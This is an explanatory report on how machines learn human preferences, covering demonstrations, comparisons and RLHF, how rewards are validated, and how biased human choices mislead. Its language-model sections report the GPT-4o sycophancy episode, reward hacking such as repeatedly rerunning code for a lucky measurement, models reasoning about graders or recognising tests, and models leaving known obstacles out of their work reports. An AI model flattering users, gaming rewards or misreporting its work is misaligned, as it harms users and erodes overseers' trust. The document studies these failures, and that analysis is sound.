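# Whether learned human preferences are checked for fit with the environment and for safety

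## How do machines learn preferences from people, and what would a check involve?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses what people do, choose or rate to estimate what they want. An algorithm turns this evidence into a numerical score, which takes the place of a goal written by an engineer, and the system then acts to make the score as high as possible.

These methods spread because goals are hard to write down. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the right score would be for a household robot or a self-driving car on a busy street. They also cite hand-written scores that went wrong, such as one that taught an agent to quit a game early to avoid penalties. They credit human feedback with a decisive part in steering large language models, the systems behind chatbots, towards what people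 want.

An accurate estimate of what somebody wants can still be a bad thing to act on. The person may have misjudged, may have chosen sensibly for one situation when the machine applies the choice in another, or may have chosen something that suits them but endangers somebody else. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, note that methods that learn from preferences generally assume users demonstrate and prefer safe options, and warn that this can be "dangerous or even fatal" where the user cannot judge safety reliably. A check here means any test of the choices, the score or the resulting behaviour before somebody relies on the system.

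### A car, a passenger and a stop sign

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. At a stop sign, drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop, which is illegal, to a full one. Suppose a self-driving car adapts to a passenger who takes the same route every morning. The crossing is usually empty, and on most days she would rather the car slowed down and rolled through.

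The environment consists of the states the car can be in (its position and speed, the condition of the road, who else is near), the actions open to it (brake, coast, accelerate) and what each action leads to. For example, braking late stops the car at the line on dry asphalt but leaves it in the middle of the junction on ice. A policy is a rule for what the car does in each state.

A reward function, or reward for short, gives a number to each state and action. The car's score for a trip is the sum of those numbers, usually with later ones counting slightly less. Researchers call the states, the actions, their consequences and the reward together a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the states, the actions and their consequences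 come with the environment, while the designer has to supply the reward.

Which policy scores best depends on the reward and the environment together. Take a made-up reward that subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 100 points for a collision, and say that rolling through saves three seconds. Rolling then scores better wherever the chance of a collision is below 3 per cent. With an open view and no traffic, the car rolls. Put a tall hedge at the corner, so that the chance rises to 5 per cent, and the same reward makes the car stop. (A passenger who really traded a crash against 100 seconds of delay would be an alarming person to learn from, but nothing in the mathematics rules her out.)

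### Learning from demonstrations

One way to find out what the passenger wants is to let her drive and record what she does. A recording of a person doing the task is called a demonstration. Here, it consists of the positions, speeds and pedal movements during each approach to the sign. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to do in each state what the driver did, which engineers call behavioural cloning.

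Inverse reinforcement learning, as formulated in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), starts from observed, optimal behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward and looks for the policy that scores best. In the inverse case, the engineer records a person's driving, assumes some link between what she values and what she does, and searches for the reward that would make the recorded driving likely. The main advantage over copying her driving is that a policy trained on that reward can handle crossings she never visited.

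The assumed link matters a good deal. If drivers always did the best thing by their own lights, a single lapse would contradict every sensible reward. A common alternative, the maximum-entropy method that Yu and colleagues describe, gives each possible course of driving τ the probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the courses the driver could have taken. Courses with a higher reward are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen now and then, so the method can put up with an occasional bad morning.

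It still cannot determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any driving at all, and many more plausible rewards fit the same driving too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the problem remains even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. In the made-up example above, a driver who puts a collision at 100 points and a driver who puts it at 10,000 both roll through a crossing with practically no traffic, so their recordings look the same. At a crossing where rolling carries a 1 per cent risk of collision, the expected loss is 1 point for the first driver and 100 for the second, against three points of saved time, so only the first should roll. Cao and colleagues show that, for a particular class of these problems, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently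 different environments resolve the ambiguity, but a passenger who drives the same route every morning does not provide such demonstrations.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. Drivers, for example, tend to want an autonomous car to drive differently from how they drive.

### Learning from comparisons

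Comparisons avoid that difficulty because the passenger only has to watch and choose. The most common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) runs in a loop. The car, or a simulator, produces two short clips of an approach to the stop sign, and the passenger picks the one she prefers. After enough picks, the engineer fits a reward model, a neural network that scores clips, so that preferred clips tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well on that model, the improved policy produces new clips, and the passenger compares those. With a language model, the two clips become two answers to the same question, and the rest of the procedure is much the same.

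The fitting step needs a formula that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A pulls ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1. Suppose the passenger compares a rolling stop with a full stop 100 times and picks the rolling stop 73 times. If p is the probability that she picks it on any one occasion, the probability of her actual record is proportional to p⁷³ × (1 − p)²⁷, which is largest at p = 0.73. Turning the formula round gives the gap between the scores:

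r(roll) − r(stop) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99

So the fit scores the rolling stop about 1 point higher. Only the gap means anything: scores of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 101 and 100. Ninety picks out of 100 would give a gap of 2.2 points. A hundred out of 100 would give no finite answer, since a larger gap always fits slightly better, and engineers usually add a penalty on large values to stop the scores running away. (The maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations gives the same 0.99 if rolling and stopping are the only two things a driver can do, because Z then has just two terms.)

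The passenger chose the rolling stop 73 times in 100, which gave it a 1-point lead in reward. A policy trained only to get the highest score will choose it every time, unless the training deliberately keeps some randomness in. Her 27 votes for stopping narrowed the lead but have no further effect. Those votes may have been noise, or they may have come from mornings when a cyclist was about, which the reward model had no input to register. Kaufmann and colleagues make the general point that engineers fit the reward model to predict choices between pairs correctly but then use it to train an agent, which may turn out worse as a result.

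The formula contains only two scores and one person's choice between them. It has no term for traffic law, for the cyclist (who took no part in the comparison), or for where the passenger was when she chose. A gap between scores that was fitted on a dry suburban street therefore carries over unchanged to a wet city centre. An engineer can give the reward model inputs such as "stop sign ahead" or "distance to the nearest cyclist", but how much weight those inputs get still depends on the passenger's choices.

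The usual way of scoring clips also ignores how good or bad the situation is at the start and end of a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that most work assumes people judge a clip only by the rewards added up within it. They describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the score, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash, though most people presumably would not. A clip of a rolling stop that ends just as the car passes the sign has the same problem, because any cross traffic arrives after the clip ends.

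### Fit with the environment, and safety

Someone could check the car for two things before trusting it. Fit with the environment means that the behaviour that scores best under the learned reward in a given environment is what the passenger wanted there. Safety means that the behaviour stays within limits that apply regardless of what her choices suggest. At a stop sign, the obvious limit is that the car must stop completely.

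A learned preference can fit the environment and still be unsafe. Suppose a passenger likes to roll through empty crossings, and her car learns to do so. The car's behavior matches her wishes perfectly, but it breaks the traffic rule each time.

Tesla sold something close to this. The recall letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), covers 53,822 cars whose driver-assistance software had a "rolling stop" function. According to Consumer Reports, the cars could pass a four-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if visibility was clear, every road into the junction had a speed limit below 30 mph, and the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles. Tesla programmed the function and did not learn it from anyone's choices, but the conditions are roughly what a careful person would list if asked when a passenger might want to roll. Even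 with these conditions, the function increased the risk of a crash, according to the regulator's letter, and the journalist Tom Krisher reported that the manoeuvre was illegal in most states. Tesla disabled the function with a software update.

Later Tesla software learned from people by imitating video of human driving. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the head of Tesla's autopilot team said only 0.5 per cent of drivers actually stop at stop signs. The figure is the company's own, given during a live stream, and it probably depends heavily on how stopping is defined. But if it is even roughly right, a system that faithfully copies human driving will roll through stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. On the same test drive, the car slowed at one stop sign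 and drove on without halting. The requirement to stop had to come from outside the driving data, and the system did not yet always follow it.

The opposite failure gets less attention. Suppose the passenger compared clips only from her quiet crossing, and always chose to wait the few times another car was in sight. The fitted reward might then put a heavy penalty on moving while any other car is visible. In a city centre at rush hour, the car's best-scoring behaviour is to stop at the line and stay there. This obeys the stop sign but does nothing the passenger wanted, because her choices never showed what she would like in steady traffic. Some preferences fail in both ways. If the car learns a preference for late braking on dry roads, its stops on ice will be neither comfortable nor legal.

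The right safety limits are not always obvious, and the law alone does not settle them. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, Tesla asks that its system be allowed in certain cases to exceed the detected speed limit to keep pace with surrounding traffic, arguing that this is the appropriate speed for the conditions. Someone therefore has to set the rule before a safety check can be done. The passenger's choices cannot determine that rule, because they are what is being checked.

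### Where a check can sit

The learning procedure has three points at which somebody can stop and look: the choices, the learned reward and the behaviour it produces.

Before fitting a reward model to the passenger's choices, the engineer can check whether the passenger could see the cross street in the clips, or whether she gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. Bad evidence is easiest to deal with at this stage, but the choices can't show how a policy trained on them will behave. Once there is a reward model, the engineer can give it situations the passenger never judged, such as a rolling stop with a cyclist ten metres away, and see which option scores higher. This can be done without driving the car, but it covers only the situations somebody thought of trying. To check the behaviour itself, the engineer can run the policy through thousands of simulated crossings, or have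 separate software hold the brake at every stop sign whatever the policy recommends. Simulation tests the car only to the extent that the simulated drivers, roads and weather resemble the real ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues say one advantage of a separate reward model is that an engineer can evaluate it in isolation before training a policy on it. Some methods, which have become popular for language models, skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from people's choices. These methods save a step, but they leave the engineer only those choices and the finished behaviour to check.

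## Are learned preferences checked before they are used?

Learned preferences are partly checked before they are used. Engineers routinely measure how well a learned reward reproduces the human choices behind it, and they test the finished system, sometimes at great length. Much more rarely, they examine which behaviour the reward itself favours before training a system on it. The evidence comes from researchers' reviews of their own fields and from what companies publish about their products, which is enough to conclude that such checks are rare but not to estimate a percentage.

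For the passenger who chose the rolling stop 73 times in 100, an engineer can fit a reward to some of her choices and count how many of the rest it predicts correctly. That share is the held-out accuracy. If the reward can use only the type of stop, it will favour rolling and be right about 73 per cent of the time. Had she chosen to roll all 100 times, the accuracy would be 100 per cent, and a car trained on that reward would break the law at every stop sign. Held-out accuracy measures only how well the engineer has captured her preferences. To find out whether a car should act on them, the engineer has to test the reward itself or the car's driving.

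### Robots and self-driving cars

Measuring the fit to human choices takes almost no extra work, because the fitting procedure already tries to maximise it. Karagulle and colleagues, for example, search for the reward that ranks as many of a user's pairs as possible the way the user did. They note that methods in this field generally assume users prefer safe options. This assumption may explain why so few people check anything else, since a reward that matches safe choices would need no other test. Karagulle and colleagues drop the assumption and restrict the reward to forms in which an unsafe behaviour can never outscore a safe one. They want the score to capture preferences independently of any particular environment, and they leave a separate planner to find a high-scoring path wherever the robot is.

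*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more refined measure of the same kind, a metric that compares how a person and a reward function rank whole patterns of behaviour. The paper also warns that the metric may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. A passenger who thinks late braking on ice is fine would rank it highly, and a reward function that repeated her mistake would get a perfect score.

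Most researchers judge a reward by training a policy on it and seeing how well the policy performs. Yu and colleagues call this approach widely adopted across reinforcement learning. The usual measures are task success rate, training speed and, in test problems where it is known, the true reward.

A recent example is *DriveReward* (2026), which presents a reward model for driving. To validate it, the developers further trained three existing driving policies on its scores, then measured how well the policies drove. In one set of tests, the model predicted PDMS, a rule-based driving score that the benchmark, NAVSIM, also uses to rank policies, so good results there show that the model imitates the rules well. A second benchmark, Bench2Drive, runs the car through simulated traffic and measures its success rate, efficiency and comfort. Adding the model's ratings, including one for legality,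 to a reward made of fixed rules improved safety across several policies but slightly reduced efficiency.

*LearningFlow* (2025) checks the reward during training. Language models write a reward function for city driving, and a policy trains on it. The language models then use the results to assess whether the reward matches the aims of the training, and revise it if it doesn't. This can catch a bad reward fairly early, but only from behaviour the reward has already produced.

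Yu and colleagues point out that when a reward is judged by the policy trained on it, the result also depends on the training algorithm and on chance in the environment. A good reward can therefore look bad because the training went poorly. More worryingly, a bad reward can look good because the policy never reached the behaviour that would have scored highest, which a longer training run or a better algorithm might find. Yu and colleagues advise combining policy performance with other kinds of evaluation, including mathematical measures of the distance between two rewards and ways of making a reward easier for people to read. The distance measures work best when the true reward is available for comparison, which it isn't with a real passenger.

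The most direct evidence about driving comes from Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. After an extensive literature search, they found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions. The only exception they mention is a list of eight sanity checks that a designer works through by hand. They doubt that the list is practical for driving, because one check is whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which nobody can determine by hand for every situation on the road.

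The rewards they reviewed seem to have many flaws that validation could have caught. Most of the publications add up separate scores for safety, progress, comfort and so on. The simplest safety scores subtract the same amount for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the publications strictly enforces speed limits, and none adapts the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. They also repeat an example from an earlier study of driving rewards, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road. If the reward subtracts points for every second of waiting, the car eventually loses more points by waiting than by crashing. With the made-up reward from the stop-sign example, which subtracts 1 point per second and 100 per collision, that happens after 100 seconds, provided the crash ends the trip.

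Engineers wrote most of these rewards by hand. Only a handful came from recordings of expert drivers, so the review is weaker evidence about learned preferences than about driving rewards in general. But learned rewards are harder to read than hand-written ones, so it would be surprising if people checked them more carefully.

Since the review, researchers have built parts of what it recommended. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a software engineering technique in which a program searches all the states that a mathematical model of a system can reach for any that break a stated rule. The reward is a small diagram of states that ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. The program tests whether the diagram always moves to a state in which no part of the reward can increase when the modelled car gets too close to an obstacle. It also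 tests whether anything can make up for a lost safety reward. If a rule fails, the program returns the sequence of events that broke it, so the designer can repair the reward before training begins.

This method tests a reward in its environment early, but it needs a reward simple enough to draw as a diagram and a trusted model of the car and its surroundings. A neural network fitted to a passenger's choices does not come as a diagram. Neither this method nor the 2025 ranking metric is the comprehensive, automatic framework that Abouelazm and colleagues wanted.

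### Language models

Developers of language models also measure how well learned preferences fit people's choices and test the finished system, but on a far larger scale. The best public description of this process at a large company is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It covers a failed update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time, and sets out the training, the tests and the decision to launch. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and then withdrew it.

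The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing people. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI treated this as a safety matter as well as an annoyance, because it could affect people's mental health and lead them to depend emotionally on the model.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

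The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had reason to think this signal would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

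Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how companies train language models, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He thinks the system then learned to exploit this reward model, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase. He also relays researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, as is the case for every thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

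Before launch, the new model went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Hands-on testing by experienced staff, who talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, mostly aimed at harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, with some tests on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result here could block a launch.
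- An A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the positive metrics, and it decided to launch the update.

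A further problem with the A/B test follows from OpenAI's description of it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. If people click thumbs-up on answers that flatter them, training on those clicks produces more flattery, which then counts as an improvement in a test that measures clicks. The test could show that the model had learned what users rewarded, but it had no independent way to show whether users were rewarding the right thing.

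The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

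OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It also says that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. In its later account, OpenAI added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

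The failure was therefore partly a poor fit with the environment. An overly agreeable model does little harm to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet but may do great harm to someone who is thinking of stopping a medicine, and a thumbs-up looks the same in both conversations. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

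OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when metrics look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, measure more carefully how well models follow the Model Spec, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce changes to its models, including subtle ones. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

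That last promise is to change the reward signal, and the others are to add tests of the finished model or change how the company makes decisions and communicates. None commits OpenAI to testing a reward signal before training on it. OpenAI wrote that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own, but did not say whether anyone had examined what the thumbs signal favoured before using it. A simple test would have been to collect pairs of answers, one flattering and one frank, and see which the signal scored higher.

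Lambert describes OpenAI's review process as standard practice and estimates that it produced hundreds of separate measurements, so it would be unfair to call the company unusually careless. But he criticizes it for making its training more complicated faster than it extended its tests, and for training on user data without sufficient controls.

### What companies disclose now

Companies usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its capabilities and safety tests. Cards from 2026 show that the lesson about sycophancy has spread. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is markedly less sycophantic than the previous version. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a largely qualitative section on users' experiences, the kind of evidence that OpenAI had overruled a year earlier.

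Most of this material concerns the finished model. Before its chapter on the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 70 pages on topics such as resistance to manipulation, health advice, invented facts, deception and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, contributed some of the tests.

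A few sections cover training itself. The GPT-6 Astra card has a short section on "metagaming" during training, which OpenAI defines in the card's change log as a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning can be a sign that the model has found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. An earlier card from Anthropic has one section on tests for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and another on a review of the training data.

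According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used automatic summarising tools to review several hundred thousand of the model's reinforcement learning transcripts. The summary also describes a case in which the model repeatedly ran the same code to get a low measurement by chance, and wrote in its notes that it was doing so.

Reading transcripts is the closest these published documents come to checking the reward. It shows which behaviour has been rewarded, including behaviour nobody thought to test for in advance. But by then the model has already received the reward, and the transcripts contain only behaviour it happened to try. The method also isn't aimed specifically at rewards learned from people's preferences. In the case of the repeated measurements, the score came from a measurement, not from anyone's preferences.

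OpenAI published the card for its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the seven highlights of the card's safety overview. Each concerns the models' capabilities, their behaviour in tests, or protection against misuse and copying. According to one highlight, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

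### Is it enough to test the finished system?

There is a good case for putting most of the effort into checking the trained model's behavior rather than its reward. People deal with what a model does and never see its reward, so strange scores for situations that never arise will not hurt anyone. Training can also correct for a flawed reward, because developers balance several signals against one another. The GPT-4o case lends this view some support, because each change had looked fine separately and the trouble came from the combination. A company that had tested only the separate parts could have missed it.

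The tests are also extensive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a series of evaluations run before the model's release. For the Claude Fable 5 release, Anthropic ran an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, and early-access customers ran their own tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes precautions at every stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protection after release.

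These tests come late and explain little. By the time a finished model is tested, the company has paid for the training and wants to release the product, so it has to weigh a vague worry against good numbers. OpenAI gave the numbers more weight. When a test does reveal a fault, it may not show the cause. A week after the rollout, OpenAI had full access to its own training process but still had only an early assessment that each change may have played a part and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. If OpenAI had known beforehand that the thumbs signal favoured flattery, it could have reduced the weight of that signal or left it out.

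In September 2026 OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently in deployment. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

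This difficulty is smaller for an ordinary reward model, which takes in an answer and returns a number, with no reasoning step in which it could detect a test. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, so the same difficulty could arise with them.

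## Why can people's choices be poor guides to the best decision?

A choice depends on what a person wants, but also on what she believes, what tempts her at that moment, how somebody put the question to her and who bears the consequences. A learning algorithm usually gets only the choice. If it puts the whole choice down to what she wants, the learned reward can predict her next answer very well and still lead to behaviour that she would regret or that would hurt somebody. (By what standard anyone can call a choice a mistake is a separate question, and a harder one.)

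Most algorithms allow only for random mistakes. Many versions of the Bradley-Terry formula multiply the gap between the two options' scores by a number, β, that represents how reliably people pick the option they prefer. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the person becomes more likely to pick the higher-scoring one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that engineers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every kind of evidence.

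Random mistakes tend to cancel out. A passenger who wants full stops but presses the wrong button one time in ten will still choose the full stop about 90 times in 100. But if something pushes her towards the rolling stop every time, a hundred comparisons will make the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer. Assuming that people choose more reliably than they do makes this worse. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone picks an option that is worse by some number of points, the probability of that pick under her true reward is at most exp(−β × points), where a higher β means the algorithm assumes she chooses more reliably. For a mistake of 2 points, that limit is 0.14 at β = 1 but only 0.00005 at β = 5, so an algorithm that assumes near-perfect choices can nearly rule out her true reward after one bad answer. They advise engineers who are unsure of β to guess low.

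### False beliefs

A passenger who considers a collision as bad as a 100-second delay should want the car to come to a full stop at the crossing with the tall hedge, where the risk of a collision is 5 per cent. But she has never had a near miss there and thinks the risk is 1 per cent, so she picks the rolling stop.

If an algorithm is given the real risk and assumes that she knows it too, it can explain her choice only by inferring a smaller penalty for collisions. Rolling saves three seconds, so at a 5 per cent risk it is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 60 points. With a penalty that low, the car will also roll through a crossing with a 4 per cent risk, where by her own values it should stop. She misjudged the risk, but the learned reward instead understates how much she cares about avoiding collisions.

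People's choices can also be poor guides when they misjudge how well the machine will perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with two routes to the same place, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long one well away from it. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that wanders a little may go over the edge. Someone who compares two clips has to imagine how the car will drive once it has learned from her answer. If she wrongly expects it to drive perfectly, she picks the short route when the long one would be safer.

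One simulation tested this on a grid of 49 squares, where an agent gained 200 points for reaching the goal, lost 200 for stepping onto either of two cliff squares and lost 1 for any other step. The agent made a fixed fraction of its moves at random and could not learn to stop. Simulated labellers compared its routes based on what they assumed that fraction to be, rightly or wrongly. When half the moves were random, labellers who knew this trained the agent to an average score of −7.36. Labellers who assumed no random moves trained it to −8.45, because it learned to walk beside the cliffs and often fell off. Undue pessimism lowered the score more. An agent with no random moves scored 7.92 with accurate labellers and 3.47 with labellers who thought half its moves were random. When 10 per cent of moves were random, however, the labellers who assumed none did better than the accurate ones and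 had the best result.

The paper also bounds the damage in a simplified setting with error-free answers. If a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ points, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ) points, where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.99, the policy can lose up to 100 points from a misjudgement of 1 point, because it may repeat the bad action many times.

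Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their choices. They recruited 259 people online and showed them 15 pairs of clips of a simulated car driving legally. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could end in a crash if done imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more careful driving. Before seeing the pairs, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and hit obstacles, and a third saw no video. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

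People who had seen the car crash chose the careful clip more often than people who had seen it drive well. The effect was small, and the analysis covered only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. So the experiment shows that beliefs about the car can shift choices, but not how wrong people's beliefs usually are. An algorithm that assumes random error would infer that the people who saw good driving care more about speed, even though the groups differed only in the video they saw.

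### Temptation and other biases

People also make choices they would rather not make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. An algorithm could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about their values.

They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward that is d days away counts for 1 / (1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. If she is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because it feels like $3.44 and the $100 feels like $3.23. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

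In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but expects that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues then gave their algorithm three trips by the same invented person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe. An algorithm that didn't allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random slip, which is implausible for such a long walk. Of fifty people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent said that the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they were about as unsure as the first algorithm. This is weak support, and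 because the person is invented, there is no true preference to check the answers against.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested how biased choices affect a language model. One of the biases appears in answers to a famous question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

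The researchers paired a sound answer with a biased one for each of about 29,000 such questions, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time before this training, and 1.8 per cent of the time after ordinary training with β fixed at 1. As with the passenger's 73 votes for rolling, a modest majority decided nearly every answer. Other fixed values of β did no better, because changing a single β for everyone scales all the gaps equally and leaves the same answer ranked first.

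Using a separate β for each comparison did help. A second language model estimated how likely it was that the preferred answer showed a bias, and the training lowered β to give suspect votes less weight. The trained model gave the sound answer 67.6 per cent of the time. The method depends on how well the second model can spot a bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training, while for the four where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The votes were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often real annotators are biased. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which of people's answers to believe.

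A less intrusive remedy is to estimate a person's β from their answers on practice tasks where the experimenter knows the right reward. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, this helped with short-sighted people, who neglect later consequences, but not with optimists, who overrate the chance of a good outcome. The best β for an optimist varied a lot between rewards, so a value measured on one task was of little use on the next.

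### Preferences formed while answering

In the errors described so far, a person has a settled preference, but her beliefs or biases hide it. Sometimes she may have no preference until somebody asks.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. One pair looked like this:

- A 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
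- A 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

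Lichtenstein and Slovic favour the explanation that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. A $16 prize therefore raises the price they set. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. One participant said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the winnings when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

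Carelessness cannot explain why students chose one bet but priced the other higher. The researchers worked out what would happen if each student had one true preference and sometimes slipped when reporting it. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 to fit the results, but it can never exceed 0.25. It comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common. Instead, students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in 3.1 per cent.

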